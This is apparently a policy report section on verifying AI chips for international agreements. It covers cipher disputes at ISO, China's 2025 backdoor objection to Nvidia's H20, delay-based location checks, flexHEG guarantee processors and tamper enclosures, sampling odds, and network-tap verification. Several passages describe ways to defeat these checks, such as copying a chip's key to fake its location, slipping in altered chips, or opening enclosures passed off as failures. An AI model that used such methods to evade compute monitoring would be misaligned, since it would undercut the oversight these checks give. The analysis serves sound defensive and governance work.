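A Soviet official examining DES in 1977 could have calculated the cost of trying every key from the published design, and would have been right to worry about it. Suspicion of the cipher's tables would have been mistaken, but the official had no good way to judge them. The explanation for the tables came 17 years later, after Biham and Shamir had made most of the secret public. An American agency that withheld the reasons behind a verification module to keep an attack secret would have the same incentive to wait until its rivals discovered the attack. DES also shows that secrecy can hide a strength, though advocates of open AI security hardware have used it as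 a warning.

### Simon and Speck at the ISO

The NSA seemed to take a more open approach in June 2013, when it published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little power or room for circuits, such as radio tags. Simon was suited to hardware and Speck to software, and each came in ten versions with different key and block sizes. NSA's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* called this look into the agency's design work "significant and almost unprecedented".

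Both ciphers use only a few simple operations, and anyone could program them from the published description. But the NSA did not publish its security analysis or explain how it chose the number of rounds. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a post on the blog of the German business school ESMT, calls publishing such information mandatory best practice. Without this information, academics who looked for attacks could not compare their findings with what the NSA already knew.

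In 2014 the United States proposed the ciphers to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets voluntary technical standards. Only four countries replied to the first request for comments. Russia and the United States were in favour, while Germany and Norway were against. This is the only time in the three cases that a rival state openly took a position, and it sided with the United States against two American allies. Supporting the proposal was easy for Russia, because an ISO standard would not have obliged it to use an American cipher.

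The opponents had a recent reason for distrust. In the 2000s the NSA had promoted Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, and the ISO had adopted it. In 2007 mathematicians in private industry showed that it could contain a backdoor. According to a September 2017 Reuters report, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden from 2013 onwards described how the agency had guided Dual EC through four ISO meetings. The documents also included a budget request for work to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". The ISO later withdrew its approval of Dual EC.

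Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate who had helped to analyse Skipjack in 1998, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers". A German delegate wrote that all seven of Germany's experts were very concerned about the new ciphers. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported Simon and Speck because nobody had broken them, but said trust in American government participants was "now non-existent". Curtis Dukes, who had run the NSA's defensive division, also questioned whether anyone needed the ciphers.

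The NSA's handling of the proposal made matters worse. Two of the ciphers' designers became editors of the draft standard, which put them in charge of answering objections to their own work. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, about half the experts who had sent comments said the ciphers' security was not yet well understood and asked for the design reasoning. One of the designers replied that providing it was not the designers' job.

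### The design notes

*SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2015) was meant to summarise the NSA designers' reasoning, but it did not give the ISO experts the security analysis they wanted. After the proposal narrowly lost a vote in early 2017, the designers agreed to provide more. That June, four years after publishing the ciphers, they released *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017).

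The notes relied heavily on previously published academic studies. The designers said they agreed with the outside results, but did not provide their own calculations or tools. They also said that every version had a safety margin of more than 25 per cent, meaning that no known attack reached the last quarter of its rounds. ISO experts checked this against other figures in the notes and got lower margins for many versions. The highest margin they got for Speck was about 18 per cent.

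The security margin of Simon with a 128-bit block and key depended heavily on a single estimate. This version has 68 rounds. The designers said that the best individual patterns stop being useful after 37 rounds, but that several patterns combined can reach further, perhaps by 50 per cent in the worst case, which makes 56 rounds. An attacker can usually deal with one more round at each end, bringing the total to 58 and leaving a margin of 10 rounds, or 15 per cent.

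When the experts pointed out the problem, Beaulieu and colleagues reduced the estimate from 50 per cent to 25. The attack would then reach only 49 rounds, leaving a margin of 28 per cent. They explained that the original figure had been a very cautious upper limit, and cited published research and their own internal analysis. They may well have been right, but the experts could not see the internal analysis, so they had to trust the NSA to accept the new margin.

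At a meeting in Berlin in late 2017, delegates asked the NSA's representatives whether the agency had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The representatives refused to answer.

The NSA may have had an innocent reason for its silence. In the 1970s it had refused to discuss an attack that DES, it turned out, was designed to resist. An honest agency that wanted to keep its methods secret might have given the ISO the same response as one that knew how to break Simon and Speck. The delegates knew about both DES and Dual EC, and Dual EC was much more recent. Partial disclosure had given them complete descriptions of the ciphers, but no way to tell whether the NSA was protecting its methods or hiding a weakness.

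### The vote in Wuhan

The NSA also withdrew the versions with the smallest blocks and eventually kept only those with 128-bit blocks, which are less vulnerable to some general attacks. These concessions did not produce a stable majority. A draft normally needed support from two-thirds of the countries voting for or against it.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
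| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot narrowly passed, but the objections continued and the ISO group asked for a third. Many countries had no strong view, and 26 abstained in the first ballot. In April 2018 the group met in Wuhan, China, with the NSA's editors joining by video call. Of the 16 countries represented, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

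The experts said officially that they rejected the two ciphers because they did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and the designers had refused to provide more information. They said the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality. Nobody had broken the full versions, and the ciphers might have been perfectly good.

Later that year, a different ISO committee accepted both ciphers. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* describes two standards, published in November 2018, for using them in radio identification tags. The committee specialises in automatic identification, not cryptography, and tag makers badly needed ciphers that would fit on tiny chips. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024, so it remains in force even though ISO/IEC's cryptographers had refused to approve the cipher.

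## China's objection to location checks in Nvidia chips

Most of the people who judged the NSA's ciphers were Americans or allies, but in July 2025 the Chinese government challenged American hardware. China's internet regulator said it was worried that outsiders could track and switch off the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. American politicians had recently proposed location checks for exported AI chips, so this is the nearest a rival state has come to judging American monitoring functions in AI hardware. However, the proposed checks were not classified, and they were meant to enforce export controls, not a treaty.

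### What Congress proposed

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common route in which a shell company legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

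On 8 May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill to help catch these shipments. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

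A second stage gave China more to worry about, because the Commerce and Defense Departments would spend up to a year assessing further mechanisms. These included "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a description that would cover a remote off-switch. Within another two years, Commerce would have to require any mechanism it found appropriate. Its report to Congress would be unclassified but could have a classified annex, so China might not have been able to read all the reasoning behind these mechanisms.

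### The summons of July 2025

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice from China's cyberspace regulator in English. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the H20's backdoor risks and submit "relevant proof materials", as translated in Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*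 (2025). The regulator did not cite any test of an H20 or say what proof would be enough. The 1990 test-ban protocol, by contrast, required written reasons for rejecting equipment.

Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. It expanded on this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in off-switch would help hackers. The company was addressing Washington as much as Beijing, because it also didn't want American policymakers to require such switches. It cited the Clipper chip as a warning and said that Clipper's flaws let malicious parties tamper with the system, but the flaw Matt Blaze found let users evade police surveillance. Nvidia also praised "independent validation" of security but did not offer Chinese engineers any design documents to validate.

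A summons can lead to a formal review, though it is not itself a penalty under Chinese law. In 2023 the same regulator took less than two months to fail the American memory-chip maker Micron in such a review, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. The authorities used quieter pressure against the H20. By 12 August 2025 they had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the chip, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

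### Measuring distance by response time

The bill did not specify how to check a chip's location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours measuring how quickly the chip answers a message. Satellite positioning works poorly in data centres because the signals don't get through the walls and are easy to fake.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and notes how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and they have to go both ways, so:

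maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × response time ÷ 2

Suppose an export licence places a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away. If the chip's reply takes four milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

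| Response time | Farthest the chip could be from Singapore | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes |

Even if smugglers used a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light, a reply from Shenzhen would take more than 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. CSET therefore expects the checks to produce leads for physical inspections, not proof of smuggling. It estimates that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Over fibre, an unexplained delay of only a third of a millisecond corresponds to 20 miles.

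The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then copy the key to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would respond in four milliseconds while the real chip ran in Shenzhen.

### What a Chinese engineer could confirm

A Chinese engineer with a legally bought H20 could learn a good deal about location checks without opening the chip. The chip's outgoing messages would normally pass through a server and network that the data centre controls, so the engineer could record them, see which computers the chip answered and confirm that its signatures were valid. The engineer could also disconnect the data centre to see whether the chip kept working when nobody could check its location.

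The engineer could also calculate how little a reply would reveal about a chip's location. The United States would probably have to put its landmark servers outside China. If a server in Seoul received a reply in 12 milliseconds, that would show only that the chip was within 1,200 kilometres, an area that includes both Beijing and Shanghai. Servers in several countries could narrow the area down, but not to a particular building.

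None of these tests could rule out an off-switch, because the signal that triggers it might arrive years later in a software update. Performance tests cannot find a hidden switch in a warhead detector for the same reason.

The regulator was partly right about tracking. James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted by Transformer, said Nvidia's own documentation showed that its processors already contained the key needed for location checks. Researchers had made the method work on the H100, a more powerful relative of the H20. The key's presence is consistent with Nvidia's denial, because the key has other uses and a chip can't report its location until someone adds the software and a server to time its replies. But a chip that has no tracking function when China buys it could be given one later. The evidence for remote shutdown was much weaker, since a location check doesn't need an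 off-switch and the regulator did not say where in the H20 one might be.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centres. Customers would install a program that would send information about their chips to Nvidia's cloud service. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that the service could estimate a chip's location from message delays, about as accurately as looking up an internet address. The feature came first to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

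Nvidia promised to make the agent open source and repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, off-switches or backdoors. Converge Digest reports that the company later published the agent's code on GitHub so that customers could audit what it collected. By then the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, also covered the H20's generation of chips.

This disclosure is partial but useful, because Chinese engineers can read the agent's code, build their own copy and compare it with the one Nvidia supplies. The agent also reports how busy the chips are and how much they use their memory. This may concern them more than location, since it could help someone tell training from inference. However, the agent runs on the server, and the allegation against the H20 concerned the chip. The agent's code does not show what the chip's own circuits and firmware can do, or what Nvidia does with the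 data once they reach its cloud.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It gave no start date. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia had introduced the software as optional less than a year earlier. An engineer who had read all of the agent's code could not have predicted the new requirement, because Nvidia imposed it through the terms of sale.

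### The bill and chip sales in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version of the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that this version gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and let the department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

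Supporters also tried to settle the argument about off-switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill, states that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the wording it quotes only prevents anyone from interpreting the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as an off-switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and the government could still try to require one under another law.

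In July 2026 the Senate prepared to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others restricting exports to China. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of politicising trade and disrupting supply chains. His remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) did not mention backdoors.

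Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott was the last key lawmaker to approve the additions, on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days, so location checks were close to becoming law. One of the other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

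By then, Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Washington still allowed case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but Nvidia had stopped making these licensed sales. Faisal reports that the company made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. He does not link the halt in H200 sales to the backdoor dispute.

### How far the case resembles a treaty

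In July 2025 Chinese engineers had no design to examine, because the bill left the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. China's objection to this public proposal therefore does not show that openness is unhelpful. The engineers knew that the United States wanted to monitor chips and might later want to disable some, but not how it would do so. A classified module would leave them in much the same position, even after it was built and delivered.

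The difference in purpose matters more. China had nothing to gain from an effective export control, which would keep chips from Chinese companies that wanted them. Under a treaty, China would also receive evidence about American data centres and might accept some risk in return. Its response to the H20 is therefore poor evidence of whether it would refuse a treaty module. China would still fear spying and shutdown, though, probably more for the large data centres that a treaty would cover than for the ones with H20s.

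As with the NSA's ciphers, there were also alternatives to the H20, including chips from Huawei and other Nvidia products.

### Security, industrial policy or bargaining

There is reasonable evidence that Chinese officials were worried about security. The Ministry of State Security gave its warning before the summons, the American bill mentioned changing what chips could do, and the guidance against the H20 was strongest for sensitive work. If security was the main reason for the objection, publishing the agent's code would not have been enough. Chinese engineers would have needed the chip's firmware and design documents, sample chips of their choice to take apart, and the right to refuse later updates. Even then, officials might have let private companies buy the H20 but restricted it in government offices, as a cautious state would with any rival's chip.

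The summons also suited China's industrial policy. The ministry had recommended domestically developed chips for key confidential posts, and two senior American officials had said publicly that selling the H20 could help curb Huawei's growth in China. A government trying to build up Huawei would have had good reason to discourage H20 purchases whatever it believed about backdoors. If that was China's motive, American proof that the H20 was harmless would have removed only the stated objection, and no disclosure would have changed the outcome.

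A third explanation, which fits the timing, is that China was bargaining with the United States. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 sales. China's commerce ministry had denied asking for that reversal, and casting doubt on the chip made it harder for Washington to present the sales as a favour. China could also easily drop the summons if the talks went well. If this explanation is right, an American concession on export controls would have done more to settle the objection than technical documents, though the documents could have given the regulator a respectable reason to back down.

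These motives are compatible, and different parts of the Chinese government may have had different ones. The embassy's 2026 complaint slightly supports the trade explanations, but the embassy was responding to three bills, two of which had nothing to do with monitoring functions.

An offer of a design audit might have helped show whether China's regulator was worried mainly about security or was protecting Huawei. Nvidia could have asked the regulator which documents and tests would satisfy it, then provided them. The regulator would have had reason to accept if security was its main concern, but would have had to keep finding new objections if it was protecting Huawei. CSET's suggestion that a third party run the landmark servers would not have helped reveal the motive, because the US Commerce Department would certify that party. If the module were classified, the United States could not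 offer an audit, and China could cite secrecy whatever its real reason for refusing.

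## Open and jointly designed security hardware for AI chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), proposed in April 2025, would do much the same job as the classified American module but give Chinese engineers the whole design. In the H20 dispute, China's regulator had no design to examine. Under the proposal, chipmakers would add security parts to AI chips so that rival states could check what the chips were doing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, in which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that all parties could trust such hardware only if its design were fully open to audit and it could resist tampering by a government.

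### A processor and an enclosure

The main part of flexHEG is a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about the chip's work. Guarantee processors on many chips can combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing. The inspecting state would learn that the claim was true, but not the exact amount of computing used.

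A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If it detects a break-in, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs the statements. An intruder might get a working AI chip but could no longer produce valid statements about it. Optionally, the enclosure could also blow many microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip.

China would want to know who could set off those fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely, and Chinese engineers could check the open design for a hidden connection. The guarantee processor might also need new firmware regularly, for example every three months, and would block the AI chip if the update did not arrive. In one version, several major states would have to sign each update that changed the rules.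 If one state refused to sign and updates stopped, data centres could stop working within months unless the states had agreed on a fallback.

Publishing the design would not remove this power, but China would know about it before signing a treaty and could bargain over it. The states could also configure flexHEG only to verify claims, not to restrict what a chip's owner may run.

### Three ways to reach a trusted design

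*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways rival states could arrive at a design they trust: reviewing an existing one, designing a new one together, or having each bloc supply its own version of the sensitive parts.

Reviewing an existing design looks cheapest and fastest, because companies already sell security modules and tamper-resistant enclosures. But most of these products are meant for commercial customers, who face weaker attackers than a hostile state. Chip companies also hurry new products to market, and they often build the security functions into other proprietary systems that competitors can't easily copy. Open-source projects avoid some of these problems. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and seL4 is an operating system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically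 that its code meets its specification.

Designers could still plant a subtle weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention DES as one reason for suspicion, though its suspect tables turned out to be strong. They think reviewers could address most of this concern by asking the designers to justify every design choice in detail. A sufficiently suspicious state might still insist on a new design.

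If the two states designed the hardware together, each side's engineers would have to justify their choices to the other as they made them. An American engineer who wanted an unusual component, for example, would have to explain why a more ordinary one would not work. Aarne and Petrie consider this particularly important for the enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography and is harder to prove mathematically.

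If states could not work together on one guarantee processor, each bloc could design and make its own to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock down. Suppose the American processor were built to hide some of China's training data in a report. The Chinese processor would produce the report without the stolen data, and the mismatch would stop anything from leaving the device. A mismatch would also block a false accusation. Countries outside both blocs could trust the pair as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable if, for example, it raised the security overhead from 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

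With duplication, however, either government could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a different answer, which would stop the device. This shared risk might deter both from doing so, but the country with more to lose from a shutdown would be in the weaker position. The device would also have to release its reports at fixed times so that their timing doesn't leak information.

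Both blocs would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several enclosures, one inside another, each from a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to build enclosures that the other could not open. Exchanging manufacture in this way would not work for the guarantee processor, because its maker could include a flaw and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips.

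The states could use different methods for different parts. Aarne and Petrie expect that the states could adapt existing software and processor designs fairly easily but may need to design a new enclosure together.

### What a classified design would have to reveal

A classified American module could still go through a review of existing designs, because the review starts with a finished product, regardless of its history. In the process Petrie and colleagues describe, the makers would share the design documents and source code with experts from the other side, who would examine each design decision in detail and investigate any that seemed suspicious or hard to justify. The makers would mitigate any flaws and correct them in the next generation. Engineers would also take apart a sample of finished components, destroying them in the process, to check that they matched the documents.

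By the end, China would know the design about as well as the Americans did, so the United States could keep it classified only during development. The United States would probably find it hardest to disclose the reasons for its design choices because, as with DES, they could reveal attacks. An engineer explaining the spacing of wires in a protective mesh might have to describe the drilling technique it was meant to stop.

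If a Chinese processor duplicated the American one's work and checked every output, the United States could perhaps share only the specification and keep its own circuits classified. China would still have to accept the risk of a deliberate lockdown, and it would need to see the designs of the enclosure and the comparison mechanism.

### Why finished chips are not enough

Giving China finished modules to take apart, instead of sharing US design documents, would not work for advanced chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain why in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by researchers at Oxford. To see the circuits, an engineer images one layer with a scanning microscope, removes that layer and images the next. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip,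 so China could never use a chip it had fully examined.

There is also no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. Chinese engineers could examine dozens of modules and find nothing, but the next one might still contain a backdoor.

Even a perfect map of a chip's circuits would not be enough to audit its design, because engineers would still have to work out what billions of transistors were for, without documents to compare them with. Comparing samples would not reveal a backdoor that every chip shared, and a firmware update after the examination could change what the chip did.

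The offer would not protect the secret well either. With enough samples and time, a Chinese laboratory might recover much of the design, while the United States would gain little of the trust it could have earned by explaining the design.

Simpler chips are easier to check. Engineers can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, though Harack and colleagues warn that chips simple enough to examine will probably be slower. They note that flexHEG offers one way around this, because states would not have to trust the AI chip itself. Only the security hardware would have to be simple enough to check. But the guarantee processor has to handle all the data going in and out of a very fast chip, and network hardware is among the areas where using older technology would probably reduce speed the most.

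### The odds of finding an altered chip

Sampling is still useful for checking whether a factory has followed an agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000 extensively. Let p be the chance that inspectors pick any particular chip. The chance that they miss it is 1 − p. If the cheat has altered n chips and the picks are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of picking at least one is therefore:

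1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 1/1,000, the results are:

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Aarne and Petrie also give the 63 per cent figure, though in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the chance that the sample includes none of the altered chips.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they pick. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63 per cent to 39 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also suggest saving money by running the most expensive tests, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten of those chips, and only imaging could reveal the alteration, they would have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching the batch.

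How much this matters depends on what the cheater wants to do. Training a large model in breach of a treaty would require many altered chips, so sampling would be a reasonable deterrent. A few altered chips might be enough to make small, forbidden changes to an existing model. Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one altered chip.

Harack and colleagues give the example of a pod, a group of AI chips inside one security boundary. The chips may handle sensitive data unencrypted, so an altered chip among them could give an outsider access to it. FlexHEG could encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, but if a thief had already copied the encrypted weights, the altered chip might have to send out only the key rather than the whole model.

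Taking a larger sample is not a practical way to find a single altered chip. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, inspectors would have to image 95 per cent of all the chips, which would destroy them.

Random delivery would help more. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that someone who altered a batch could not direct it to a particular buyer. If a Chinese company bought 5 per cent of the chips, a single altered chip would have a one in 20 chance of reaching it. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to spy on a chosen customer, but would not stop a host from altering a chip after delivery. The enclosure and random inspections at data centres would have to guard against that.

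### Designing and building the hardware together

Harack and colleagues conclude that states may have to design and build new verification hardware together because finished advanced chips are hard to check. The flexHEG studies reach a similar conclusion, but the three reports are not fully independent because Onni Aarne worked on all of them.

Aarne and Petrie describe how states could oversee a factory that made guarantee processors. Its machines could be locked to produce only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would watch the work. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and each batch would be split at random among several testing sites. Anyone trying to cheat would have to alter the machines without the overseers noticing, get the chips past the tests and then avoid the final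 sample.

They expect that even an imperfect version of this would make the factory a less attractive target than other parts of the system. This is plausible for a dedicated plant making one fairly simple processor, but doing the same for the AI chips themselves would be much harder. Harack and colleagues point out that companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC keep their lead partly through trade secrets, which joint checks of production could reveal. The companies and their governments would probably object strongly. Nobody has yet developed a way for a rival to check advanced chip production without learning those secrets.

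Joint manufacture is more realistic for security devices separate from the AI chips, because older factories can make them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices with as little as several months of focused work, whereas new functions inside AI chips would take several years to spread.

Harack and colleagues also want at least one open project to develop verification tools that anyone could use. Open development differs from joint development. Chinese engineers could read the design of an open American project, but they might have no say in it until the Americans had made the main decisions. A joint project would let them object earlier, but if the two governments kept the results to themselves, nobody else could look for mistakes. Britain and Norway published the design of their jointly developed warhead detector, and later analysis still found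 faults in it.

### Secrecy and tamper protection

The case for secrecy is strongest for the enclosure, because knowing its layout would help an attacker. Harack and colleagues say that tamper resistance is very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend a lot of time and money, so an American official could reasonably conclude that the layout should stay secret. Aarne and Petrie start from the same weakness but conclude that the enclosure needs the closest collaboration.

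They address the argument for secrecy directly only when discussing the oversight of factories. They say the main potential attackers there are the participating states, which will know how the oversight works anyway. Publishing it would therefore mainly let independent experts look for problems. The same reasoning applies to an enclosure that the United States and China design together, but not to a classified American one, because China would not know its layout when the first modules arrived.

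China might learn the secret layout quickly. Suppose a company installs 100,000 enclosed chips and 1 per cent fail each year. A Chinese laboratory could open 20 others and pass them off as failures among the 1,000 genuine ones. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips fail often enough that losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make missing or damaged ones harder to explain. They also suggest that each device log when it was switched off, so that the owner has to account for those periods. These rules might keep the layout secret for longer, though it is hard to say how much longer.

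In return for that delay, China would have to accept an enclosure that might contain a hidden transmitter or, if it had the optional fuses, a way to destroy the AI chip on command. China would be especially unlikely to accept that second risk in its largest data centres.

As a compromise, both governments could know the layout but not publish it. This would keep it from thieves and other states while letting American and Chinese engineers fully audit the design. American engineers would still have to leave out military anti-tamper techniques to protect them from China, which might make the hardware less secure. Countries outside the agreement would also have less reason to trust the hardware.

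Some information could stay secret without preventing a design audit. Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep parts of their tests for AI models secret, so that developers can't prepare models specifically to pass them. Inspectors could also withhold which chips they planned to examine. Each enclosure could also have a physical unclonable function, a component identifiable by tiny random differences in its materials. Like a glitter seal, it is hard to copy even when both sides know how it works.

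### Research that both countries could trust

Joint design would have to begin well before a treaty. Petrie and colleagues expect that very strong physical security and sophisticated verification methods could take several years to develop. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Harack and colleagues say that work on equipment to check missiles leaving a Soviet facility began years before the two countries signed it.

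Petrie and colleagues outline a less collaborative way to start. Demand for early versions would come from companies that want to protect their models and from American export controls. These versions might rely on ordinary locks, seals and cameras. Governments would then extend their use to international agreements and open the designs to foreign experts. This would save time, but China's reaction to proposed location checks suggests it would distrust hardware that began with export controls. Chinese engineers would also join after others had made many of the important decisions.

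Some Chinese and Western specialists are already discussing an alternative. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification, alongside three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The Safe AI Forum, which supports international dialogue on AI safety, published the paper on 24 November 2026. Its 12 authors include Wang Dong, Lu Chuanying and Jeffrey Ding.

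Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and companies. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it is a sign that specialists from both sides can work on the problem together. IFP's plan, by comparison, leaves China out of the development work.

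## Checking AI data centres without trusting the other side's chips

Jointly designed security chips could take years to develop, and the two states would still have to check that the finished chips matched the design. Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, advises researchers to put far less effort into processors that two rivals can both trust. Each state would instead trust only its own processors, and simple optical parts would let it check everything the other state's processors sent out.

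Cankaya doubts that anyone can prove an advanced chip harmless. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the traces of other elements in its silicon. The change adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear specialists spent three decades on trusted electronics and, in Cankaya's view, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computers for re-running AI work "a tall order", but still wanted work on them to start early.

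The new plan is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya published the draft partly so that engineers and diplomats would point out its mistakes.

### One request through the system

Suppose the United States and China agree that large data centres may run only approved AI models, and a customer asks a model in a Chinese data centre to translate a contract. The request enters through a cable fitted with an American network tap, a device that copies the cable's traffic. The translation leaves through the same cable. The tap also copies file transfers, engineers' log-ins and other customers' requests, and cannot distinguish between them.

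The tap calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, for each group of data packets. The hash is a commitment, a record that fixes what the data are without revealing them, so nobody can swap them later. Each hash has to cover enough varied data, because an inspector could identify a short, predictable message by hashing every likely guess.

The American inspectors receive only the hashes. The Chinese operator keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.

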